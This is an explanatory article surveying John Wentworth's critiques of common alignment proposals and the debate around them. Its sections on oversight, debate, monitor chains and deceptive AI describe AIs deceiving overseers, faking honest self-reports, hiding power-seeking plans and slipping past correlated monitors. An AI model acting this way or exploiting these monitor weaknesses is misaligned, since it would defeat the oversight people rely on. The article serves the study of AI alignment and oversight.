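# John Wentworth on newcomers' first ideas in AI alignment and the "Why Not Just..." sequence

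## What does Wentworth say newcomers to alignment propose first?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the goals people want them to. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, publishes mainly on the web forum LessWrong under the name johnswentworth. His technical work concerns agency and "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that very different minds, human or artificial, will settle on many of the same concepts for describing the world. He also trains newcomers, and in the summer of 2022 he mentored about a dozen of them through MATS, a programme for people entering the field.

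Wentworth (2022) argued in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, published on 9 September, that most people arrive in alignment with one of a handful of proposals, and that these do not address the hard part of the problem. The hard part is whatever would still make a smarter-than-human AI unsafe even if a proposal worked as designed. For instance, an AI might learn to give only answers that people approve of and still be dangerous if people approve of answers whose consequences they have not understood. Wentworth thinks the hard part is mainly problems that people do not know to look for. He describes the essay as "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", and its figures are guesses rather than survey results.

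### The funding argument

Wentworth says newcomers to alignment mostly have the same ideas, so bets on them succeed or fail together rather than independently. This is his main objection to a suggestion he had heard more than once, that alignment research has plenty of money and should fund nearly everyone who wants to try it. People who suggest this often compare it to venture capital, where investors expect most companies to fail and a few to pay for all the rest. They reason that if a few alignment researchers likewise produce more than everyone else combined, and funders cannot tell in advance who they will be, then a funder should spread money over many independent bets.

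An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose 100 people apply for money, each with a different idea that has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. If 75 of the applicants instead share a single idea, which works for all of them or for none, the funder still pays 100 people but supports only 26 different ideas, and the chance of at least one success falls to about 41%. The average number of successful applicants is two in both cases, but in the second, much of that average comes from a 2% chance that 75 people succeed at once with the same idea, and the last 74 of those successes add little benefit to the world.

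The example leaves out differences in execution. Suppose the 2% combines a 20% chance that an idea is sound with a 10% chance that any one person carries out a sound idea well. With 75 people on the shared idea, somebody will almost certainly carry it out well if it is sound, and the funder's chance of at least one success rises to about 52%. Duplicated effort therefore helps somewhat, though 100 separate ideas would still help much more. Wentworth allows that one or two people might pursue each unpromising approach, to make their bets less correlated with everyone else's, while most researchers ignore it.

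The example also assumes that people keep the idea they came with, and a commenter named Yitz challenged Wentworth on this. Yitz argued that flawed first ideas are no reason to refuse someone money, since a person who can work on alignment full time will probably outgrow them sooner. Wentworth answered that he wanted newcomers funded, but with the explicit aim of getting them from a first idea to useful work, instead of leaving that progress to chance. David Manheim, another commenter, thought the disagreement was even narrower. He said almost anyone promising could already get a few months' money to learn, and the open question was whether to fund the particular project that person proposed. On this reading, the argument from correlation bears on what funders should pay newcomers to do, and gives funders little reason to turn newcomers away.

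A later commenter, a senior researcher from another discipline, observed that insiders in a young field also tend to share hypotheses, tools, analogies and even tastes, and so explore only a small part of the space of possible ideas. The commenter acknowledged having a stake in the matter, as an outsider hoping for invitations. Still, a funder who took correlation seriously would have to check for it among established researchers too, and Wentworth's essay doesn't compare them with newcomers.

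### The proposals

The idea Wentworth hears most often is to train an AI to help align AI. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest some version of it first. In some versions, the AI interprets the internals of another AI. In others, it points out problems in another AI's plan so that a human judge doesn't have to find them unaided, or it helps people design an aligned AI in the first place. All of these versions have people rely on an AI that may not itself be aligned.

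Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. A neural network stores what it has learned in a vast number of unlabeled numerical weights, and researchers try to work out which patterns inside it correspond to which concepts. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that older styles of AI, which use logic or explicit probabilities, have the same difficulty, though many people suppose they avoid it. His example is a small causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl popularized, in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these wets the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Such a diagram seems easy to read. In the discussion under another post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), he describes how this can mislead an engineer, who finds a node named "will_kill_humans",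 sees it set to 99% false, and concludes that the system will not kill humans. The name doesn't justify that conclusion, because a programmer typed it and the node may not track what it names.

People who know less of the standard arguments tend, Wentworth writes, to propose training an AI on human feedback. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model that gives each output a score *r*. A common choice sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at

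1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a large gap means near certainty. Reinforcement learning then shifts the original model towards outputs with high scores. AI companies were already using RLHF in 2022 to make language models more helpful. Wentworth's doubt concerns systems whose mistakes the raters would fail to notice, because the score measures the raters' approval and nothing else.

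The same newcomers often propose building a system, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it, and building again until the problems go away. Most engineering works this way, but the method requires failures that people can see and survive. Wentworth expects that people won't be able to see or survive some of the important failures in alignment.

Newcomers who like theory, or who have a background in older kinds of AI, tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, so that a machine could learn what people want by watching them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the AI infers a person's goals from behaviour while acting to serve them. Formally, CIRL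 is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goals, written θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches the human. Because it scores well only by serving a goal it is unsure of, it has a reason to observe, ask and accept correction.

Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of CIRL. He worked it out in notes from about 2016 and 2017, published it in 2020, and by 2022 counted it among the Bad Ideas (the capitals are his). The appeal is easy to see: a designer need not write down human values, because the machine will find them. What schemes of this family leave unsolved lies in the step from behaviour to goals. When the robot sees an action *a*, it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

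P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) · P(θ).

The term P(*a* | θ) is a model of how a person with goals θ would act, and the game does not supply it. Suppose a person buys a useless pill, believing it improves health. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that the person wants to be healthy or enjoys taking the pill. If it assumes that people know what pills do, it may give the purchase a probability of 10% if the person wants to be healthy and 90% if they enjoy the pill. After one purchase, it is 90% sure that the person enjoys the pill. More observation makes the error worse, and after three purchases, treating each as separate evidence, the robot is 99.9% sure. Better assumptions about human mistakes would help in this case, but somebody has to provide them for every way people misjudge the world.

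Wentworth's later work on what he calls the pointers problem deals with a related difficulty. People want things, such as health or a friend's happiness, as they appear in their own picture of the world, and an AI with a different picture needs some way to locate what those words refer to. The robot also accepts correction only while it thinks it has more to learn about θ, so it has no reason to keep accepting correction once it becomes confident in a wrong answer.

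Wentworth thinks newcomers used to start with worse ideas than any of these, before Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality and AI, spread the basic arguments.

### The "Why Not Just..." sequence

The September essay contains almost no argument that the common ideas are bad. When a reader, Chris Leong, asked for one, Raemon, another member of the forum, pointed to a collection of Wentworth's posts under the title "Why Not Just...". Its posts include the following, in order of publication:

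- *Godzilla Strategies* (June 2022), on plans that rely mainly on one AI to protect people from another.
- *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (5 August 2022), on splitting a hard problem into small pieces for separate workers.
- *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (August 2022), on what good interpretability tools would make possible.
- *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (12 August 2022), on supervising an AI by inspecting its thoughts.
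- *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* (August 2022), on training an AI to imitate people.
- *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022), on fixing problems as they appear.
- Two posts of March 2023, one on building AI tools for alignment researchers and one on handing alignment research itself to an AI.

The list only partly matches the catalogue of first ideas. None of these posts is mainly about CIRL, and the post on retargeting presents Wentworth's own proposal. In it, he assumes that an AI plans using a general search process, which can work towards many different goals, and that it has internal concepts close to human ones. Researchers with good enough tools could then find the search process and the concept they wanted the AI to serve, and point the search process at that concept. Wentworth offers this as a baseline for judging more complicated schemes, and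 doubts that it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Wentworth openly says the collection is rough. In the post on problem factorization, he said it would probably be a series of uncharitable rants, starting with *Godzilla Strategies*, that convey his underlying intuitions. He added that his considered opinions are usually kinder. When a reader complained that one-sided rants leave others to correct the errors, he agreed but still thought the format worthwhile, because it let people argue directly with the intuitions behind his views and because a fuller treatment would have taken so long that he would never have written it. Raemon recommended the sequence but called its contents "somewhat rough takes". Under the September essay, Wentworth also said that much of his writing from the preceding month or two was mediocre by his usual standards, because he had been setting down his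 views on strategy very quickly. Overstatements and forceful conclusions in these posts are therefore weak evidence about whether his position is right.

### Hubinger's objection

The essay's most highly rated reply on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for researchers, came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had written a well-known overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger thought that training an AI to interpret, criticise or help design another AI were all reasonable directions for research, though he granted that nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. He objected to treating them as answers to alignment because they were "entire research topics unto themselves". Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, had learned the same about his own plans after discussing them with people at a conference.

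This removes much of the disagreement. Wentworth and Hubinger can both tell a newcomer that "train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" does not yet specify what to build, or why the result would be safe. Hubinger's description also weakens the funding argument, since people working on the same topic may be making different bets. If the 75 applicants in the example were pursuing ten distinct approaches within that topic, the funder would hold 35 bets, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 41% to about 51%.

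But it would rise only if the ten approaches could fail separately, and Wentworth thinks that many of them share a weakness. In the discussion under *Godzilla Strategies*, he says he means plans whose primary mechanism of alignment is one AI saving people from another, and he cites most of the strategies in Hubinger's overview as examples. He is less critical of using AI systems as research assistants with a human in the loop. He writes that such a plan has problems but "is basically not a Godzilla plan".

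## Why does Wentworth think feedback, testing or a second AI would miss the problem?

Human feedback relies on raters to notice a fault in time to correct it, repeated testing relies on developers, and supervision by another AI relies on that AI. Wentworth's objections are mostly reasons to expect that all three would miss a serious fault.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth grants that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment, he thinks, people will probably survive advanced AI anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two of those cases were already familiar. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or an AI might behave well during tests in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth spends most of the essay on more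 ordinary failures. His argument divides possible futures rather sharply, though, and some research might make iteration work on a problem where it used to fail, by finding a way to test for something that was previously untestable.

### Faults that become harder to see

Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently and customers have at least as much trouble as before. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the payments reward any habit that reduces the number of messages.

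He thinks RLHF works the same way. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and raters can recognize 80 of them. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the 20 that raters can't recognize. The developers see mistakes fall from 80 to eight, a 90% improvement, while the total falls from 100 to 28. The model has improved, but raters can't see most of its remaining mistakes, and further training will favour any new mistake that they overlook and score highly. This can happen with weak models too, since people systematically overlook some things.

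Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes problems less visible, and he knows of no other alignment scheme that does. The size of this effect depends partly on developers, who can keep some tests out of training. Those tests may still reveal mistakes that raters missed. But a developer who finds a problem this way may train the AI until the test no longer detects it, which Wentworth considers one of the most likely ways for an AI company to fail.

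He also considers the objection that large organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He answers that wiping out humanity was very hard with twentieth-century abilities.

### Faults that nobody knows to look for

Testing can miss a problem even when nothing hides it. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works and he shares it online, but someone later discovers that it can easily be turned into a bomb. The model's answer would have revealed this if he had asked, but testing how well the generator produced power would not have prompted him to ask.

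An AI could suggest questions, but a person then has to judge the suggestions. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder through what looks to the lord like a strange ritual with manure. One AI warns that the powder will explode, while another says the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and trying the recipe would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. Consulting a human expert raises a similar problem, because people outside a field are bad at telling its good practitioners from its bad ones.

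Some faults also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to show that it harmed people. In other cases there is no agreed result to test for. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't easily find ways to help Bob work out whether he should.

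Max Harms, who works on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He imagined an AI about as capable as a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150, which accepts correction reliably only in situations like those it met in training. Its developers read its reasoning, study its internals and set traps for bad behaviour. Harms and Wentworth agree that careful iteration from this starting point would probably fail to produce a fully correctable machine. Wentworth is sure it would fail, and Harms is not. Harms roughly estimated a 25% chance of disaster from a jump in abilities, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the developers should be aiming for. The chance of escaping all three is then

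0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

This treats the dangers as independent. If they tend to strike together, the chance of escaping them all is higher, and could reach 30%.

In the discussion, Wentworth objected that training can reward an AI for text that sounds like an honest search of its own mind for bad motives, but can't directly reward the search, and faking the text may be easier than doing the search. Harms compared the AI to an algebra student who passes many different tests, some without the teacher in the room, and said each pass is at least some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who infer something hidden from something easy to measure are usually so wrong about how the two relate that they should ignore the measurement. This claim is much stronger than saying tests are imperfect, and he supported it with a general view of how measurement goes in practice, not with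 evidence about AI tests.

### Asking one AI to guard against another

The name "Godzilla strategies" comes from a comic essay in which the computer scientist James Mickens compared using software to correct hardware errors with asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth calls such strategies brittle, meaning that they fail beyond recovery when anything unexpected happens, and he argues that something unexpected will always happen. They can't recover because people brought in the AI to notice problems they couldn't notice themselves, so nobody is left to catch the ones it misses.

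If one AI oversees another and raises no concerns, the people relying on it will take that as a sign of safety, even if it missed a problem. If one AI designs another, a flaw in the designer can pass to its successor. Wentworth adds that if people had a better way to detect misalignment in the successor, they would already have used it on the designer. A commenter disputed this last point, arguing that a well-meaning but not very competent designer might produce a more capable, badly aligned successor, so a check could pass the designer and still fail the successor.

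In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides, much as two lawyers who know a case better than the jurors argue opposite sides at a trial. Each lawyer gains by exposing the other's errors. This works well when the jurors can judge the error for themselves, for instance by comparing a witness's story with a dated receipt. But if the verdict depends on a dispute between two chemists, the jurors may just believe the more persuasive one. Neither lawyer has a reason to mention a fact that would hurt both sides. A court can hear an appeal if new evidence turns up, but Wentworth is worried about mistakes that leave nobody able to appeal.

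Experiments show that debate can help a judge who lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for opposite answers and could support them with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% with debate and 48% without help. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again beat a weaker judge answering alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. The results were mixed when both had the same information and the debaters were only more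 capable.

The second situation is closer to the medieval lord's. He couldn't follow the explanation, so even a genuine quotation from a chemistry book would not help him much. In both studies, the experimenters also chose the questions and knew the right answers, so neither study tested whether debaters would raise a danger that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

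Several commenters answered that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. One worked for a company whose storage products detect and repair hardware errors at many levels. Another listed cases of one computer supervising another, such as small "watchdog" circuits that restart a frozen phone.

Wentworth replied that data storage relies on a theory that engineers understand very well. A common kind of computer memory stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the machine flips it back. If two flip, the machine detects the error but can't repair it. Engineers can prove this in advance because they can list every way one or two bits might flip. Wentworth said he would be far more optimistic about AI oversight if alignment had theory this solid, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI's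 goals could go wrong.

The first commenter thought that many imperfect safeguards might still be enough. If one AI's only power is to switch off another, its failure leaves people no worse off than they would have been without it. A different commenter expressed the benefit as a multiplication: if a main AI fails with one probability and its monitor fails with another, multiplying them gives the chance that both fail. The general rule is

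P(both fail) = P(main AI fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the main AI has failed).

Say the main AI fails 10% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of ordinary faults. If the monitor does equally well on the main AI's real failures, both fail together 0.1% of the time. But if developers trained both on similar data and the monitor misses half of those failures, both fail together 5% of the time, 50 times as often.

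More monitors help only with the faults that they don't all overlook. Let *c* be the share of faults that every monitor misses, and suppose each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. With *n* monitors, the share of faults that escape is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1^*n*.

If *c* is zero, three monitors let through 0.1% of faults. If *c* is 5%, three monitors let through about 5.1%, and even a thousand would let through 5%. Wentworth expects *c* to be large. He wrote that when an AI starts to think in a new way, all the monitors trained on its old thinking could fail together, even if the AI deceives no one.

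Another commenter added that engineers usually plan for random failures, while a misaligned AI might look for gaps. A simple checksum catches a random error in a file, but somebody who alters the file on purpose can recalculate the checksum to match. Someone also replied that people on LessWrong tend to exaggerate how hard security is, and that partial successes count.

A commenter made a similar point under *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* (August 2022), a post that compared building one AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned to building many, of which 10% are aligned. The commenter said that people who give a figure of 10% often mean that the usual methods will align either every AI or none of them. If so, building 10,000 AIs gives no better odds than building one.

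Wentworth answered the off-switch argument by limiting his objection mostly to plans that rely on the second AI for safety. He thought good interpretability tools might make such a plan work, but the safety would then come from the tools, which a plan without the second AI could also use. He also pointed out that a safeguard helps only if it doesn't create new ways to fail. When readers asked whether Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla wasn't better than Mega-Godzilla alone, he answered that Tokyo still gets destroyed. One of them objected that this considers only the worst case. The objection seems right up to a point, since an overseer that stops one disaster in five is worth having unless people take bigger risks because they have it.

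### Competition and chains of overseers

One commenter argued that weaker parties routinely do better when powerful ones compete for their approval, as customers do when companies compete and small states do when several superpowers want their support. The commenter also denied that the second AI adds to the danger. People could run either two copies of the same AI or one copy each of two different AIs, and with two different AIs they might tip the contest towards the more helpful one.

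Wentworth doubts that people would have anything to offer competing AIs that could change the balance between them. Customers can offer money and small states can offer territory or votes, but he expects that once AIs reach about human level, being easy to copy and able to coordinate easily will give them such an advantage that human support will hardly matter. Competition is therefore most promising while people still control things the AIs need, such as computing power.

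Another commenter thought that Wentworth had started at the wrong end, and that a sensible plan would begin with a Tokyo policeman, whom people understand. He would help create a slightly stronger policeman, who would then do the same. If a policeman did not know how to make a safe successor, he could say so and the process would stop. Wentworth replied that a chain of 100 creatures between the policeman and Godzilla only adds places for something to go wrong. The commenter answered that there could be many interlinked chains, so that people would survive the failure of a single link.

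Both have a point, and how strong it is again depends on how independent the checks are. If each of 100 links holds with 99% probability, the whole chain holds only about 37% of the time. If each link instead has two independent checks that each fail 1% of the time, and the link fails only when both do, the chain holds about 99% of the time. If the second check always fails along with the first, the chain again holds only about 37% of the time.

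In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) estimated how such chains might perform. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive the other, fitted curves to the results, and calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. One of those games involved hiding a backdoor in computer code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures suggest that small steps alone aren't enough to make the plan work, but they come from games with known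 rules, where the overseer knows what kind of trick to expect.

In *Discussion on utilizing AI for alignment* (August 2022), a summary of a conversation with Wentworth, he accepts that weak AIs can help people work on alignment but doubts that AIs too weak to be frightening could help enough.

### Must a dangerous AI think about deceiving people?

Wentworth argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* that an AI could kill people as a side effect of something else, much as builders can wipe out a plant without ever thinking about it. Some supporters of oversight hope to inspect an AI's thoughts and catch it planning to deceive them, but they might find no such plan.

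Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on keeping untrusted AIs under control, thought this unlikely. He argued that people will be watching for an AI that tries to gain power. If they fail to notice one, the most obvious explanation is that it was trying to hide, which requires thinking about what people notice. He allowed that a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore human resistance, as people building a house can ignore ants. Wentworth said his disagreement with Shlegeris depended on this point, because he expects AI to be that much more powerful than people.

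Shlegeris then suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its plan, since a wrong answer to such an easy question would probably be deliberate. Wentworth answered that nobody knows how to train an AI to look up the answer in its own picture of the world and report it. A model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would only predict what text usually follows the question. People could then inspect its thoughts, correctly find no intention to deceive, and still be mistaken in trusting the answer.

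William_S, another commenter, asked why an AI that could not answer this question could still design a working fusion generator. Ramana Kumar replied that a developer can measure whether a generator produces power and train the AI on the result, but cannot similarly measure whether people will really be happy with a plan. William_S proposed rewarding an AI for criticisms that persuade people a plan is bad. He recognized that the AI might also learn to make good plans sound bad, but thought the problem was hard, not hopeless.

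Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made an argument that doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is. While the AI runs on computers that people supervise, many of the easiest ways to get what it wants, such as openly asking for more resources, would reveal its intentions. If it consistently picks harder plans that reveal nothing, there must be a reason, most likely that people would otherwise shut it down. Shah recognized that training might have given the AI habits of avoiding revealing plans automatically, but he hoped that the people overseeing its training would notice those habits forming.

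Wentworth told Shah that the size of the power gap was not the crux of their disagreement, and that his argument applies even to AIs only slightly more capable than people. He thinks a less capable overseer usually doesn't know which details matter. If people would never notice a plan's bad effects, an AI asked whether they would be happy with the plan could truthfully say yes.

The disagreement in the two exchanges depends on how many harmful plans people would notice if the AI made no effort to hide them. A search for deceptive thoughts is a good way to catch a harmful AI if people would notice nearly all such plans, because an AI that escapes detection has then probably been thinking about its overseers. If people would notice only a few, the search could work perfectly and still miss most of the danger. Shlegeris's position is stronger if taking power requires many separate steps. Even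 if people notice only one step in five, an AI that pays no attention to them has about an 11% chance of getting through ten steps unseen. But that calculation assumes that each step gives people an independent chance to notice, and people who don't understand the purpose of the first step may not understand the other nine either.

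## Why does Wentworth doubt that the work can be divided up or handed to an AI?

A well-organized group of overseers might catch serious faults that a single overseer would miss. Paul Christiano proposed the best-known version of this idea, called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person has only a short time to answer a question but can pass subquestions to other people, who work under the same rules. If the question is whether a city should build a bridge, the person at the top might ask how much traffic it would carry, and somebody several levels down might spend ten minutes on the price of steel.

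In practice, the workers would be copies of an AI trained to imitate a person. Developers can record people working for ten minutes much more easily than for ten years, so they would train the AI on short tasks and rely on the tree for long ones. In each round of training, the current model would answer questions with help from copies of itself, and developers would train the next model to give the whole group's answer on its own. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, or roughly 10^30. Supporters hope the system would be far more capable than a person, even though each step is one a person might take. This requires problem factorization, which means splitting a problem into pieces small enough for workers who know little about the rest.

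### Splitting the problem and joining the answers

In his August 2022 post on problem factorization, Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to have a bureaucracy's usual faults. He thinks most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organizations perform badly largely because coordination is scarce. Someone has to divide the problem into pieces, explain them, and notice when the answer to one changes the question in another. A commenter who had worked in engineering teams said the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, which only a person who understood both would see. Ten people on such a project had to keep explaining things to each other, and the commenter thought that replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

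Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But aligning AI by dividing up the work would mean splitting nearly every subproblem at every level, and he thinks a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something important could spoil the result. He said he would be much more optimistic about dividing up work in mathematics than in anything that involves the real world.

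He also argues that honest workers can pass wrong answers up the tree. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the assigned question and instead gives a persuasive but mistaken argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The next worker is convinced and passes it on. In a huge tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest to resist.

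A simple model shows what this depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a worker at one level returns a message of this kind, and let *s* be the probability that a worker who receives one passes it on. If every worker consults two others, the probability at the next level up is

*s* × (1 − (1 − *p*)²).

When *p* is small, this is about 2*sp*, so the messages become more common at each level if *s* is above one half and rarer if it is below. If workers pass on 90% of them, a message that starts in only one answer in a thousand will reach the top of a tall tree about 89% of the time. If every worker consults ten others, the messages die out only if workers stop more than 90% of them. The model leaves out good answers that might compete with the bad ones, but it still suggests that workers' honesty matters less than their ability to recognize a bad argument. Wentworth thinks copies of himself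 would watch for this problem, though he isn't confident they would avoid it, and he suspects that most people overrate how well a bureaucracy of their own copies would work.

### Ought's relay experiment

Wentworth's experimental evidence comes from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break reasoning into parts. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020) describes how programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes on a shared document and program, then handed them to somebody who had not seen the earlier work. Wentworth recalls turns of about five minutes, but says he isn't sure.

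Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 players worked in turn for a total of nearly seven hours, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. One participant later described needing their full ten minutes just to read a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

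Wentworth says the players "utterly failed" to divide the problems. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans don't mention this, and they conclude more cautiously that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They add that they made no rigorous comparison and that practice might help. Their totals support this caution. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. A lone player might therefore also have failed to solve many of the unsolved problems in the same time.

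The relay also differs from HCH because its players worked in a line and could all see the whole problem. Wentworth remembers hearing in the summer of 2019 that the experiment was still to come, so he may have been thinking of Ought's later work with trees, where workers saw only their own piece. In another experiment, Ought showed each participant a single step of an argument about a film review. Participants caught some bad arguments by finding an implausible step. This result is more encouraging than the relay's, but the task was much easier.

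Shah had expected the relay to go badly. He predicted it would take more than 50 times as long as one person working alone on one hard problem. On an easier one, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and find the answer. He was still hopeful about HCH, so the experiment can't settle his disagreement with Wentworth.

### Shared goals, free labour and identical workers

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied that Wentworth was relying too heavily on experience with human institutions. Employees want different things, including credit for themselves, whereas copies of one person would have the same goals. HCH could also add coordinators almost for free, which a company can't do because employees are expensive.

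Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and didn't fight over credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the covid pandemic, where housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they were allowed to do. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed to pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. They already trusted each other to be honest, so the price helped mainly because it let each person see how much risk an outing imposed on everyone else. Wei Dai agreed that prices can carry information, but asked why an unlimited supply of free labour couldn't do the same. When someone else suggested devoting most of the tree to organizing itself, Wentworth said that designing a good organization seemed about as hard as alignment.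 His answer leaves much of Wei Dai's question open, although Wei Dai was himself sceptical of HCH.

Shah added that developers could work out a detailed procedure once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth agreed, and said that supporters should make such procedures central to their proposals and test them on people. Shah also argued that a tree of 2^100 workers could use strategies unavailable to any human organization. Wentworth found this less convincing, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. When each imagined a group of copies of himself, Shah thought a coalition would do much better than one Shah. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would do much better than one, but that he would have little use for a large team.

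### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. Non-experts in a subject work with a model that has extensive knowledge of it and try to do as well as experts. The experimenters withhold the experts' answers and use them for scoring. The non-experts represent people who will one day have to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

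Wentworth loved the idea but thought the results were predictable. He compares the model to a lawyer and the non-expert to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows the business and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows which facts about the business matter legally. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better contract than the two together. He says people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and have found no general solution. An owner with both kinds of expertise is a high standard, however, and owners still hire lawyers because the two together do better than the owner alone.

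An early test is consistent with both points. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman, Jeeyoon Hyun, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions, some about stories too long to read in the time allowed. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone or people without it, but remained below expert level.

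These participants had the whole question in front of them, whereas the business owner has to work out what to tell the lawyer. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Guy Parsons and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the owner's in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them, and they often left out symptoms the model needed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning users. The participants also used ordinary chat, not a method designed to help them supervise an expert. But the result shows how much less useful a capable model can be to a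 person who doesn't know what to mention.

### Imitating researchers

Developers could also train an AI to imitate alignment researchers and run it much faster than people can work. In *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*, Wentworth argues that a faithful imitation will mostly produce what the researchers would have produced anyway. If one group in ten would solve alignment in a decade, a developer could run a few dozen imitated groups and look for one that succeeds. If only one in a million would, the developer would have to search among a million imitations, or push the model towards something people would almost never write. The search then selects anything that looks like a solution, and the training on real researchers gives much less reassurance about the output.

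### The ignorant client

Wentworth turned to the idea of having AI systems do the research in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent. At most two lines on a flat surface can be perpendicular to each other, but the client doesn't know enough to see that her request is impossible. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in her position. However expert the AI is, they won't know what they need or which questions make sense.

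He thinks the video is too optimistic because the client in it has managed to hire a real expert. People who know little about a field often hire someone equally clueless, or someone who hides problems. With an AI, people choose which behaviour to train instead of whom to hire, and raters who can't distinguish good alignment research from confident nonsense will reward both. If they also fail to notice that the result is bad, they won't know to correct it.

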